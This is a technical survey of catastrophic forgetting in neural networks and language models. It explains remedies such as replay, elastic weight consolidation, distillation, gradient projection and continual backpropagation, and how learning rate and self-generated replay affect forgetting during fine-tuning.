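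Luo and colleagues found a similar order of events in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after step 100. Before the deterioration, the model recovered French immediately when French text returned to training, but afterwards it relearned French much more slowly. Luo and colleagues think that when a different prompt brings back a model's lost abilities, as in the study by Kotha and colleagues, the model has stopped using those abilities but its internal representations of them have not yet deteriorated.

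This slow loss resembles the erosion in Palit's experiments, but the proposed causes differ. In Palit's equations, the damage accumulates while the model makes errors on the new facts and is tied to the overlap between particular keys. In Luo's account, random fluctuations between batches are enough to cause the loss, even after the model's behaviour has stopped changing. Pulling the weights toward their original values preserved the deleted rules' representations, while weight decay could speed up their loss.

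### What separates lost access from erasure

Forgotten facts are hidden if one correction that contains none of them brings many of them back. This is possible when training has made a change that affects many of the facts at once, such as a common shift in their hidden states or a change in how the model responds to a type of question. Removing one direction from each weight update, or retraining on biographies of people not covered by the forgotten facts, corrects the shared change. Facts are erased if training has damaged them individually, and the model then has to see each one again to recover it.

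A failed attempt to recover knowledge doesn't prove that it was erased, because another correction might have worked. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), which studies private information in language models, similarly argues that low recall in response to direct questions implies neither deletion nor intact storage. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined deliberate removal of knowledge from small networks whose way of encoding it was known. After two removal methods that left most of the encoding in place, the knowledge could return even when the networks were then trained on data that did not contain it.

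Relearning speed gives a finer measure. If the old network relearns the material no faster than one that never learned it, nothing useful for relearning remains, even if a probe finds traces. Many cases fall between that and full recovery. In Zhou's, the model still held part of the fact, but this reduced the updates needed to relearn it by less than a quarter.

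## What reduces forgetting, and what that shows about the cause

Each remedy for forgetting is also a test of an explanation, because it works by changing one particular quantity. In the earlier algebra, a gradient step on a new example b changes the loss on an old example a by about

−η · e(a) · e(b) · K(a, b)

where η is the learning rate, e is the error on each example, and K measures how strongly a step on one example moves the answer to the other. Replay adds steps on a itself. Weight penalties and gradient projection restrict the step on b so that less of it reaches a. Distillation penalizes any change in the answer to a. Separate weights make K(a, b) zero. More varied old data can shrink e(b), because the model already copes better with what comes next.

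### Replay

Replay keeps a memory, or buffer, of old examples and mixes some into every batch of new ones. The answer to a stored example a then changes by

Δf(a) ≈ −η · [e(b) · K(a, b) + e(a) · K(a, a)]

K(a, a) is a sum of squares, so the added term always pushes the model's answer on a toward its correct value, as in the earlier example of mixed batches.

The simplest way to fill the memory is reservoir sampling. A program with room for M examples stores the first M, then stores each later example, the nth, with probability M/n, in place of a random stored one. Every example so far is then equally likely to be in the memory, and the method works without information about where a stage ends. Choosing which stored examples to replay is a separate problem. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) describes maximally interfered retrieval, which estimates the step that the new batch would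 cause and replays the stored examples whose loss that step would raise most. These are the examples for which the product at the start of this section is largest.

Replay's main drawback is the extra computation it needs. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that if a program samples evenly from everything seen so far, the chance of drawing any particular new example keeps falling as the memory grows. If the amount of replay is fixed instead, each old stage gets a smaller share as more stages are added. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested a fixed amount on a language model trained on five domains in turn. With seven replay steps per stage, shared among all earlier domains, logic received 16 steps over the whole run and safety received one. These runs ended 0.9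 to 2.0 points below a simpler recipe, which used no replay during the stages and added 35 recovery steps at the end, taught by copies of the model saved after each stage. Giving every earlier domain seven steps per stage put replay 0.8 points ahead on nine of the tests, but that run took 174 steps in total, compared with 139 for the simpler recipe. The simpler recipe's results suggest that much of the forgetting could be repaired with little training, which fits the evidence that forgotten knowledge is often only hidden.

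More replay is not always better. In robot learning, *ACCRUE* (2026) reports that 10 to 20 stored episodes per finished task were too few, and 200 gave worse results than 100. When the stored data were demonstrations, however, keeping all of them gave the least forgetting. *Replay on Demand* (2026) compared a fixed share of replay with one that varies during training, when adapting a language model to German. Training with the fixed share until convergence, on up to 2.27 times as many tokens, improved adaptation but did not consistently balance adaptation and forgetting better than the varying share.

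With a large enough memory, replay also no longer remedies sequential training but replaces it with ordinary training. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) makes this point about a learner that replays 80 old pictures with every five new ones. About 94% of the pictures in each update are then old.

Replay mixes old data into training on new data, which restores the old data's influence on the weight updates. Its success is good evidence that forgetting happens partly because sequential training lacks this influence. The path the weights take also matters, because even a network that keeps training on all the old data shows a stability gap, a temporary drop in old-task performance when it starts a new task. Under real drift, where the correct labels for the same inputs change, replay trains the network on labels that are now wrong.

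### Penalties on changing the weights

In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which stores no old examples. Instead, it adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of the old stage, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, the average squared slope, with respect to that weight, of the log-probability of the model's answers on old data. According to *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a weight with Fᵢ close to zero contributed little to the old task and can move freely. The method stores two extra numbers for every weight, wᵢ* and Fᵢ.

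The method solves the example with four animals perfectly. With squared error, Fᵢ is the average squared slope of the score with respect to weight i. On white animals, this is 1 for the contrast weight and 0 for the ear weight. The penalty therefore holds the contrast weight at 1 and leaves the ear weight free, so for any positive λ the loss reaches zero only at (1, 3).

This success depends on how the network represents its features. Suppose it used the sum and the difference of contrast and ears, each divided by √2. The white cat's features would be (0.71, 0.71), and both weights would have a Fisher value of 0.5. The penalty would then resist movement equally in every direction, so the weights would follow the same straight line as in plain training but stop earlier, after a distance of 1.8/(1 + λ/2). With λ = 2, the white cat scores 0.28 and the black cat 0.10, which is barely right. With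 λ below about 0.9 the classifier gets the white animals wrong, and with λ above 2.5 it gets the black ones wrong. The products of the two slopes would help, because they show that the old answers depend on the sum of the weights and not on their difference. EWC discards these products because a large network has too many pairs of weights to store them all.

High confidence also weakens the estimate. For a two-way classifier with the logarithmic loss, each Fisher value is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to its answer. This factor is 0.09 at 90% confidence and 0.001 at 99.9%. The penalty that protects old data therefore weakens as the model fits them better, unless the developer raises λ to compensate.

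A shared readout causes a different failure. Hidekel and Raviv trained small networks on digits and CIFAR-10, each split into five stages of two classes, with either one readout for all ten classes or a separate readout for each stage. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Method | Digits, one readout | Digits, separate readouts | CIFAR-10, one readout | CIFAR-10, separate readouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
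| Plain training | 19.7 | 92.2 | 17.5 | 79.2 |
| EWC | 19.8 | 98.4 | 18.7 | 88.4 |
| Replay | 56.7 | | 21.5 | |
| Distillation | 80.3 | 99.3 | 29.0 | 89.2 |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) cut forgetting on CIFAR-10 from 16.7 points to 1.2 when the network had separate readouts. With one readout, it did no better than plain training. For comparison, a network that knows only the last pair of classes scores about 20%.

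After a network had learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9 with EWC, it labelled 98.7% of old digits as new ones. But when Hidekel and Raviv restricted its choices to the old digits, it was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 29.8% after plain training. So EWC had preserved most of the network's ability to tell old digits apart, but had not stopped the scores of the new digits from rising above those of the old ones on old pictures. The Fisher values ranked the weights almost exactly by their influence on the vulnerable output patterns (rank correlation 0.996), so a poor choice of weights didn't cause the failure. The penalty slowed each weight separately, which roughly halved the change in the old answers, but it couldn't prevent a particular combination of changes.

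These results imply that class-incremental forgetting has at least two parts, damage to old distinctions and competition from new labels, and that protecting important weights mainly addresses the damage. EWC should therefore do better in the animal example, which has no new labels, though that isn't guaranteed in practice. In *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning* (2026), a study of recognising hand gestures from muscle signals, networks with replay lost 1.8 to 5.8 points on earlier stages. Networks with EWC lost 16.2 to 28.5 points, about as much as unprotected networks.

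EWC can also make a network's representations less organised. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning*, measured how tightly each class's representations cluster around their average over 30 stages. Compared with a network trained on all the data together, the clusters became looser under EWC and stayed tighter under plain training. Li and colleagues attribute the loosening to EWC's limits on weight changes, which restrict how well later stages can organise their features.

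In the fairest comparison of EWC with replay, the better method depended on the network. *Layers Matter* (2026) tested both on CIFAR-100 in stages, with replay memories of 500, 2,000 and 6,200 pictures. The largest memory takes up about as much storage as EWC's extra numbers do for the smaller of the networks tested. On deep residual networks, replay won at every memory size. On the smaller network, which started from random weights, every version of EWC beat replay at every memory size, and combining EWC with only 500 stored pictures beat replay alone. The comparison matches storage but not computation, since each replay update processes as many old pictures as new ones.

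### Keeping the old answers

Distillation penalizes changes in the network's answers and lets the weights move however they like. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the earlier model and trains the new one to match it on a set of inputs, called anchor points:

L(w) = L_new(w) + μ · Σ D(f_old(x), f(x)), summed over the anchor points x

where D measures the difference between two sets of answers and μ sets the strength. It differs from replay in that the targets come from the old model and not from stored labels, so van de Ven and colleagues describe it as closely related to replay. Some methods combine the two by storing old pictures together with the scores that the model gave them at the time. One of these, DER++, reached 65.9% on the digits with one readout, against 56.7% for ordinary replay.

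Distillation depends heavily on the choice of anchor points. With old pictures as anchors, accuracy on the digits improved from 67.1% with 20 anchors to 92.4% with 200. The best-known version, learning without forgetting, stores no old pictures and uses the new ones as anchors. In the animal example, the old model gives the black cat −0.8, so distillation pulls the score toward −0.8 while the label pulls it toward 1. With equal weight on both, training stops at 0.1, with the white cat at 0.28, which is the same as ending plain training early. The loss includes the old model's mistakes on black animals but not its correct answers on white ones. Van de Ven and colleagues note that the approach tends to work well when old and new inputs have similar structure, as natural photographs do, but that this isn't guaranteed.

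Distillation sometimes succeeds where EWC fails, as on the digits with one readout, probably because it directly constrains the old answers, including how high the new labels score on old pictures. The same gap appeared on a frozen pretrained network with 100 classes in ten stages, where distillation reached 39.8% and EWC 9.9%. But distillation fixes the answers at only a few anchor points, which leaves the answers elsewhere free to change, and forgetting with distillation was still 77.4 points on CIFAR-10 with one readout.

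### Removing the harmful part of a step

Gradient episodic memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced together with backward transfer, uses stored examples to check each step and doesn't train on them directly. Before each update, the program computes the gradient g on the new batch and a gradient for the stored examples of every earlier stage. If g points against any of these, the program replaces it with the nearest gradient that doesn't raise the loss on any earlier stage, to first order. That means solving a small optimisation problem at each step, with one more gradient to compute for every stage. In 2019 Arslan Chaudhry and colleagues simplified the rule as A-GEM, which uses a single gradient g_old, averaged over a random batch from the memory:

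if g · g_old < 0, use g − [(g · g_old) / (g_old · g_old)] · g_old; otherwise use g

The subtraction removes exactly the part of the step that would raise the average old loss.

In the four-animal example, the rule prevents further harm to the old answers but does not repair harm already done. Suppose the memory holds the white cat and the white dog, and the learning rate is 0.1. At the start of the black stage, the white animals have no error, so g_old is zero and the rule does nothing. The first step lowers the white cat's score from 1 to 0.856, as in plain training. At the second step, g is (1.296, −0.972) and g_old is (−0.144, 0). Their inner product is −0.187, so the program removes the contrast part and keeps (0, −0.972). After that, only the ear weight changes, and training ends at weights of about (0.856, 2.81). All four answers are right, but the white cat's score stays at 0.856.

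The model could therefore learn black animals without losing performance on white ones, since most of each step was useful and the harmful part could be removed. Some harm remains because a step that doesn't raise the average loss on old examples can still raise the loss on some of them. In ordinary replay, each stored example affects the update in proportion to its own error. A-GEM performed slightly worse than replay in Cossu and colleagues' virtual-drift runs, described earlier.

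Other projection methods store directions instead of examples. Gradient projection memory keeps the directions that carried most of the old data's signal and removes them from every new gradient. On the frozen network with 100 classes, it scored about 10%, the same as EWC and roughly what a classifier would score if it knew only one of the ten stages. Such methods can also forget little because they learn new data poorly. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports that changes raising the plasticity of projection methods by 10% or more also increased forgetting by about 10%, although final performance still improved.

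A recent variant needs no old data. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) treats the strongest directions of each weight matrix as the ones that hold existing abilities, and keeps every update out of them. In language models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, ordinary fine-tuning lost more earlier ability as the amount of new data grew, while the restricted version held steady. The study didn't tune each method's learning rate separately to compare how much each learned for the same amount of forgetting, so slower learning may explain some of the benefit.

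### Separate weights for each stage

If each stage has its own weights, K(a, b) is zero for examples from different stages, and nothing is forgotten. A developer can train a new network for every stage, or freeze the old weights and add new units. In the animal example, one copy of the weights would stay at (1, 0) for white animals and another would end at (−0.44, 1.08) for black ones, and each would be perfect on its own coat colour.

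The program must then choose a copy for each test picture. A simple rule based on coat colour would work here, though it could fail on a grey cat. Choosing is much harder when the stages have different classes, because working out which stage a picture comes from then means working out most of what it shows. Van de Ven and colleagues say that inferring the stage is often found to be particularly difficult. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* notes that, as stages accumulate, such systems can fail by running out of capacity or by sending inputs to the wrong part of the network.

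Using separate weights for each task also prevents transfer, where training on one task helps with another. The twenty small networks for rotated digits, described earlier, were barely more accurate after one pass than a single shared network. Forgetting is thus a side effect of sharing weights, but without any sharing there is no reason to use one network.

### Retraining on everything

Training a new network from scratch on all the old and new data avoids drift altogether, so other remedies should be judged against it. Dohare and colleagues call it the most common strategy for adding substantial new data, but it can be very expensive, and it is impossible if the old data are gone.

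GDumb, a related method that uses fewer resources than this baseline, is surprisingly competitive. It stores examples as replay does, but when it needs a classifier, it trains a new network on the stored examples alone. In the comparison on CIFAR-10 in *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning*, GDumb with a 50-layer residual network had a diagonal accuracy of 87.9% and forgetting of 9.0 points. With five stages, the formula for final accuracy gives about 81% for GDumb and 82% for ordinary replay, which learned each stage better but forgot more. Continuing to train the old network through all five stages therefore added about one point. Such results depend on the protocol, and *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that surveys repeatedly warn that reported gains vary with the order of the stages, the size of the memory and how the optimizer is handled between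 stages.

A network that keeps training as data is added can end up less accurate than one trained from scratch on all the data. Dohare and colleagues added the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time and kept every old class in the training data, which removed the usual cause of forgetting. Once the network had been trained on all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on the same data. The first network had lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning, and replaying all the old data did not restore it in this case.

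### More varied old data

A developer can also reduce e(b), the error on new data that drives the updates. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that combine objects on a map to make a goal object. Each agent trained on one set of tasks and then on another, and the first set varied in its number of maps, objects or recipes (the order in which objects must be combined). More variety of any kind lowered the agents' initial prediction error on the new tasks, but only more recipes clearly reduced forgetting, so a smaller initial error wasn't enough by itself. In a second simulated world, more variety in objects did reduce forgetting. Training first on 1,000 different assignments of objects instead of one raised backward transfer from about −0.8 to about zero.

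Over ten sets of tasks in a row, very high variety unexpectedly caused the agents' success on new tasks to level off, while they kept improving on old tasks that they no longer practised. Seth and colleagues found the same pattern with several learning algorithms and network sizes. This suggests that reducing forgetting does not necessarily help agents keep improving on new tasks, or vice versa.

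### Sutton's claim that forgetting is curable

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to the summary of an interview about his new lab in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton co-authored the 2024 paper by Dohare and colleagues that presents the method, and he started the lab to build an AI that learns in real time (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

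Continual backpropagation is ordinary training plus a slow replacement of little-used hidden units. The program keeps a running score, called utility, for each unit:

u ← 0.99 · u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ |w_k|

where h is the unit's activation and the w_k are the weights that carry it to the next layer. At each step it makes a tiny fraction of the units in each layer eligible for replacement, lowest utility first, and skips units that are too new to judge. A replaced unit gets fresh random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it has no effect on the output. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the program replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates.

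The evidence for continual backpropagation is strong, but it concerns plasticity. In one experiment, networks learned to tell apart a new pair of ImageNet classes in each of thousands of stages. Ordinary networks at first reached up to 88% accuracy, but by the 2,000th pair they did little better than a linear classifier. Continual backpropagation prevented this decline. But the test after each stage used only the current pair, so it did not measure forgetting. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, where the method completely removed the 5% shortfall, Dohare and colleagues kept the old classes in the training data "to focus on plasticity rather than on forgetting".

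The utility score could increase forgetting, because it depends only on recent data. Suppose one hidden unit responds only to white animals. During the black stage its activation is zero, so its utility shrinks by 1% with every update, falling below 1% of its earlier value after 500 updates. The unit is then among the first candidates for replacement, although the network's answers on white animals depend on it.

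The idea of measuring usefulness can be turned toward protection, and this may be what Sutton has in mind. Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, estimate how much the loss would rise if a weight were set to zero, and scale the result to a number U between 0 and 1. Each step then moves the weight by

Δw = −η · (gradient + noise) · (1 − U)

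Moving useful weights less protects them, and the noise keeps useless ones adaptable. Elsayed and Mahmood also describe a version that scales only the noise, not the gradient. They say it can help only against loss of plasticity, because the gradient can still overwrite useful weights. This version is closer to continual backpropagation, which renews unused units but does not protect the others.

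In their experiments, the protected version matched or beat every other method on streams with hundreds of changes. But they scored each method on the latest examples, on the reasoning that a learner which keeps its useful features will do better on later tasks. This tests whether old features remain available for new problems, and a network could pass while giving wrong answers to old ones. The estimate of usefulness also comes from the current data, like the utility score, so it has the same blind spot for white animals. (The estimate is a running average, which only delays the problem.)

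Other groups' results on whether continual backpropagation reduces forgetting are mixed. Li and colleagues found that it kept each class's readout weights much better aligned with that class's average representation than plain training or EWC did. But a simple penalty on large weights did the same, and alignment doesn't measure how many old answers the network retains. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that continual backpropagation generally failed to improve on its base method in simulated robot control, and concludes from this that stability was the bottleneck there. *Class-Incremental Learning for Honey Botanical Origin Classification with Hyperspectral Images* (2025) adds continual backpropagation to existing remedies for forgetting rather than replacing them.

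The published experiments therefore support only the claim that networks can keep learning for thousands of stages if something keeps renewing their unused units, which is narrower than Sutton's claim. To find out whether the same ideas can cure forgetting, researchers would have to train a network on each stage without the old data and then score it on the earlier stages, a test that Dohare and colleagues deliberately left out.

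## Forgetting when language models are trained further

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a very large and varied body of text, such as web pages, books and computer code. They, or anyone who downloads the model, can then fine-tune it on a much narrower dataset, such as law questions or worked mathematics problems. This change in training data is an abrupt drift, like the switch from white animals to black ones.

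Most of this drift is virtual, because the right answers to old questions, such as what the capital of France is, don't change when a model is trained on law questions. Some of it is real and deliberate, as when a model is fine-tuned into a chat assistant. On a web page, one question may follow another, as in a quiz, but the assistant's developer wants the model to answer the first one. Fine-tuning may therefore raise the loss on web text partly by design, while a drop in arithmetic scores is unintended.

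*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a model fine-tuned to estimate the nutrients in meals described in English. When the input was "Hello, world!", the fine-tuned model returned an amount of carbohydrate. Before fine-tuning, the model had recognised that the input had nothing to do with food.

### How much ability models lose

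Luo, Yang and colleagues trained models with 1 to 7 billion weights on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and writing headlines (*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, 2023; journal version 2025). The table gives the models' scores on other abilities, in percent, before the first task and after the last.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Reading |
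|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-1.1B | 27.2 → 23.8 | 47.4 → 42.0 | 36.8 → 27.3 |
| BLOOMZ-7.1B | 33.1 → 25.6 | 59.2 → 49.2 | 48.8 → 33.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 37.3 → 24.1 | 58.7 → 40.4 | 41.4 → 27.6 |
| Alpaca-7B | 39.3 → 29.9 | 60.1 → 53.7 | 44.5 → 37.6 |

Luo, Yang and colleagues measured forgetting as the fall in each score divided by its starting value, averaged over the five tasks. By this measure, the larger models forgot more. The average fall in knowledge was 9.5% for BLOOMZ-1.1B and 18.4% for BLOOMZ-7.1B. But the knowledge test has four answer choices per question, so guessing scores about 25%. The smaller model started two points above that level, so its score could not fall much, while the larger model's score fell to that level. The researchers also suggest that larger models lose more because they start higher.

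Alpaca, which is LLaMA after extra training on 52,000 varied instructions, lost much less performance than LLaMA did. But such training doesn't reliably protect against forgetting. BLOOMZ, which had similar extra training, lost a larger share of its scores than the original BLOOM.

More recent models show large losses too. Tang and colleagues compared 16 popular public models, fine-tuned for mathematics or coding, with the models they were made from. On average, fine-tuning for mathematics raised accuracy on competition problems from 11.3% to 56.0%, but lowered scores for following instructions from 71.3% to 52.7%. Fine-tuning for coding raised the share of programming problems solved from 20.1% to 55.5%, but lowered accuracy on questions asked in conversation from 95.9% to 62.2%. After adding three nutrition models that they had trained, the team found an average loss of 33.2 percentage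 points over 11 measures of general ability. Without two nutrition measures, which each fell by about 76 points, the average loss was 23.7 points.

Losses can also vary widely between subjects. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on LIMO, a small set of worked mathematics problems, lowered its scores in all 14 subjects of a harder knowledge test. Scores fell by 12.0% in engineering, 0.9% in mathematics and 0.1% in business.

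### Similar gains with very different losses

Much of this damage may be avoidable. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned the same models on the same data with different learning rates and batch sizes. The table compares large batches at a high learning rate with smaller batches at a rate 5 to 10 times lower. It shows the gain on the new task and the average change over five unrelated tests, both in percentage points.

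| Model and new task | High rate: gain | High rate: other abilities | Low rate: gain | Low rate: other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | +9.3 | −33.0 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +22.6 | −25.9 | +18.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, knowledge | +4.3 | −24.0 | +6.2 | −2.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | +26.3 | −20.8 | +24.6 | −3.9 |

The high-rate settings come from an earlier study by Howard Chen and colleagues, who attributed the forgetting to the source of the training text. Ordinary fine-tuning uses answers that someone else wrote, while methods such as reinforcement learning train a model on its own outputs. Chen and colleagues argued that training on its own outputs protects a model's old abilities. On the larger model's knowledge task, the low-rate settings matched reinforcement learning on both counts, but for the smaller model, reinforcement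 learning still retained more.

Low learning rates don't always avoid the trade-off between learning new skills and keeping old ones. When Joshi and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to answer bar-exam questions, the best compromise gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 on other abilities. Settings that lost at most 2 points gained only 7.3. A method that trains on the model's own outputs gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4.

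Scores fell most on tests that require free-form responses, such as writing code, solving mathematics problems or refusing harmful requests. At the highest learning rate, they fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. Some of the ability that seems lost may therefore only be hidden, in the sense described earlier.

Developers can't easily predict the loss of old abilities from measurements of the fine-tuning run itself. Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved and how the loss on the new task fell, but neither measure separated harmful runs from harmless ones. Developers therefore have to test old abilities, though a few tests may be enough. In the same experiments, three of the nine tests (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as all nine.

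In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend a small learning rate as the first remedy for forgetting. If that isn't enough, they suggest giving each token in the training data its own weight in the loss.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), by contrast, a lower learning rate led to more forgetting. When Qwen3-14B-Base was fine-tuned on reasoning problems, its score for following instructions fell from 64.2% to 54.3% after one pass over the data at the higher rate, but to 40.5% at a rate five times lower. Incomplete training at the lower rate does not seem to explain the difference. A second pass brought that model's score on reasoning problems like the training data close to the other model's (88.9% against 90.5%), but its instruction score was still only 41.6%. It may matter that this was a base model with no earlier training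 as an assistant, whereas the models in the study by Joshi and colleagues already had such training.

### Why smaller steps do less damage

A lower learning rate wouldn't reduce forgetting in the cat-or-dog classifier with two weights. Training on black animals moves the weights along the same straight line to the same point, however small the steps are. The benefit of a lower rate in language models must therefore come from something the classifier lacks, most likely features that change during training.

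Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) tested how the learning rate affects forgetting in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, using four models with about a billion weights each. They compared runs at the same fine-tuning loss, so every model had fitted the new data equally well. Models trained at higher learning rates scored lower on general abilities, and their internal representations had turned further from those of the original model, as measured by the angle between the main directions of each.

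The researchers then examined single steps. As they lengthened a step, the features moved further in proportion, but the loss fell by less and less for each addition. Suppose a step of length s lowers the loss by

g · s − ½ · h · s²

where g is the slope and h the curvature. If the features move by an amount proportional to s, the movement per unit of progress is proportional to 1/(g − ½hs). With g = h = 1, this is 1.05 for a step of 0.1 and 2 for a step of 1. The longer step thus changes the features almost twice as much for the same improvement on the new data.

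Most of the difference between learning rates appeared early in training. Joshi and colleagues also found that severe forgetting begins early, so stopping sooner would not prevent it. Rofin and colleagues compared models matched on training loss, but didn't examine how well the models handled new examples of the fine-tuning task.

### Replaying text that the model writes itself

A lower learning rate limits how much the model changes, but gives it no information about what to preserve. Replay provides that information by mixing old kinds of data into the new training data, and companies already use it. In *Domain Adaptation of Foundation LLMs for e-Commerce* (2025), developers continued pretraining a model on a mixture of online-shopping text and general text. As they raised the share of shopping text, the model got worse at predicting general text, but its scores on general tests didn't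 change. Improvements on shopping tasks became smaller above a share of 50%, so the developers chose 50%.

Most people who fine-tune a model don't have its pretraining data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, get around this by letting the model generate its own replay data. They freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning, sample text from the copy, and train with the loss

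L = L_new + λ · L_replay

where λ sets the strength of the replay term. This is distillation, described earlier, with anchor points that the old model writes itself. At each position in the generated text, L_replay compares the frozen copy's probabilities q for the next token with the current model's probabilities p, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) · log[q(v) / p(v)], summed over all tokens v

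The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

A simpler choice for L_replay is the ordinary next-token loss on the generated text. Over whole texts x sampled from the frozen copy, the KL divergence is the average of log q(x) − log p(x). The first term doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so lowering the divergence means lowering the average of −log p(x), which is the ordinary loss. The two choices therefore give the same gradient on average, but the ordinary loss is noisier. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and both models give them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The KL gradient is zero. The ordinary loss pushes the first token's score up with strength 0.4 when the sample contains that token and down with strength 0.6 when it contains the other, and these pushes cancel only over many samples.

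In a first test, a transformer with 2 million weights learned four tasks on three-digit numbers in turn: adding, reversing the digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1,000. Accuracy on each earlier task collapsed when the model trained only on the new one, but the model forgot nothing when generated examples of the earlier tasks were mixed in.

The team then pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. With plain fine-tuning, the model learned the new text well but got worse at the old. The KL penalty, with λ = 10, led to the least forgetting, and generated text worked as well as real pretraining data. Replay with the ordinary loss did only slightly worse.

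Replay also allowed faster training. In models with 6 million weights trained on English and then on Spanish, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but needed more steps. At very low rates, halving the rate doubled the training time without protecting English any better. With English replay in each batch, Marek and colleagues could use a high rate and reach the same Spanish loss much sooner, with little forgetting.

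Only one of their experiments used a model with a billion weights. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. This model had been trained to answer users, so it wasn't obvious how to make it produce text like its pretraining data. Given only the marker that opens every pretraining document, it wrote passages resembling research abstracts, essays and Python programs. The KL penalty on this text almost eliminated forgetting, as did the same penalty on the pretraining data of a different model, OLMo 3. Training on the OLMo 3 data with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than plain fine-tuning, probably because the model was then learning a second new dataset.

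The Verilog experiment measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. These resemble the tests whose scores changed least in the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, so the result doesn't show whether replay also protects abilities such as writing essays or refusing harmful requests.

### Models with no room left

Replay can preserve old knowledge only if the network can hold it alongside the new. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores about 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights could store at most about 3 megabytes. They trained one such model on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per weight, and another on 20 tokens per weight. They then trained both on Spanish with the KL penalty. The model trained on fewer tokens improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other could improve at Spanish only by getting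 worse at English, and λ only controlled the trade-off between the two.

The linear models of Evron and colleagues recover from forgetting when some set of weights fits the data from every stage. A network close to capacity has no such set, even though the drift is virtual. In these experiments, a strong penalty preserved performance on English but kept the small or heavily trained models from reaching the target loss on Spanish, even after 100 passes over the data.

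To separate the effects of size and skill, the team pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss. The larger ones forgot less, with and without replay, but replay had a much stronger effect than size. The earlier comparison found that larger models lose more, but its models started with different abilities, and the weakest had little to lose.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. The copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the copy that had seen 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on a test of science questions. They call this catastrophic overtraining. Adding the same amount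 of random noise to the weights also did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained.

Their analysis of a two-layer linear network shows how further training can make a network more fragile. The network learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the loss by σ², but it also increases the loss caused by later noise by about 2dγ²σ, where d is the number of inputs and γ² is the variance of the noise. Once σ falls below 2dγ², each further feature therefore raises the network's loss after the noise is added. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05 the threshold is 0.5, so a feature of strength 0.4 removes 0.16 from the loss and adds 0.20.

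Rofin and colleagues instead attribute overtraining to the gradual lowering of the learning rate during pretraining. If a loss has curvature h, a gradient step with rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. When h exceeds 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time, so training can't settle there. Lowering η raises this limit and lets the weights settle where the loss is more sharply curved. Fine-tuning from such places moves the features further for the same progress.

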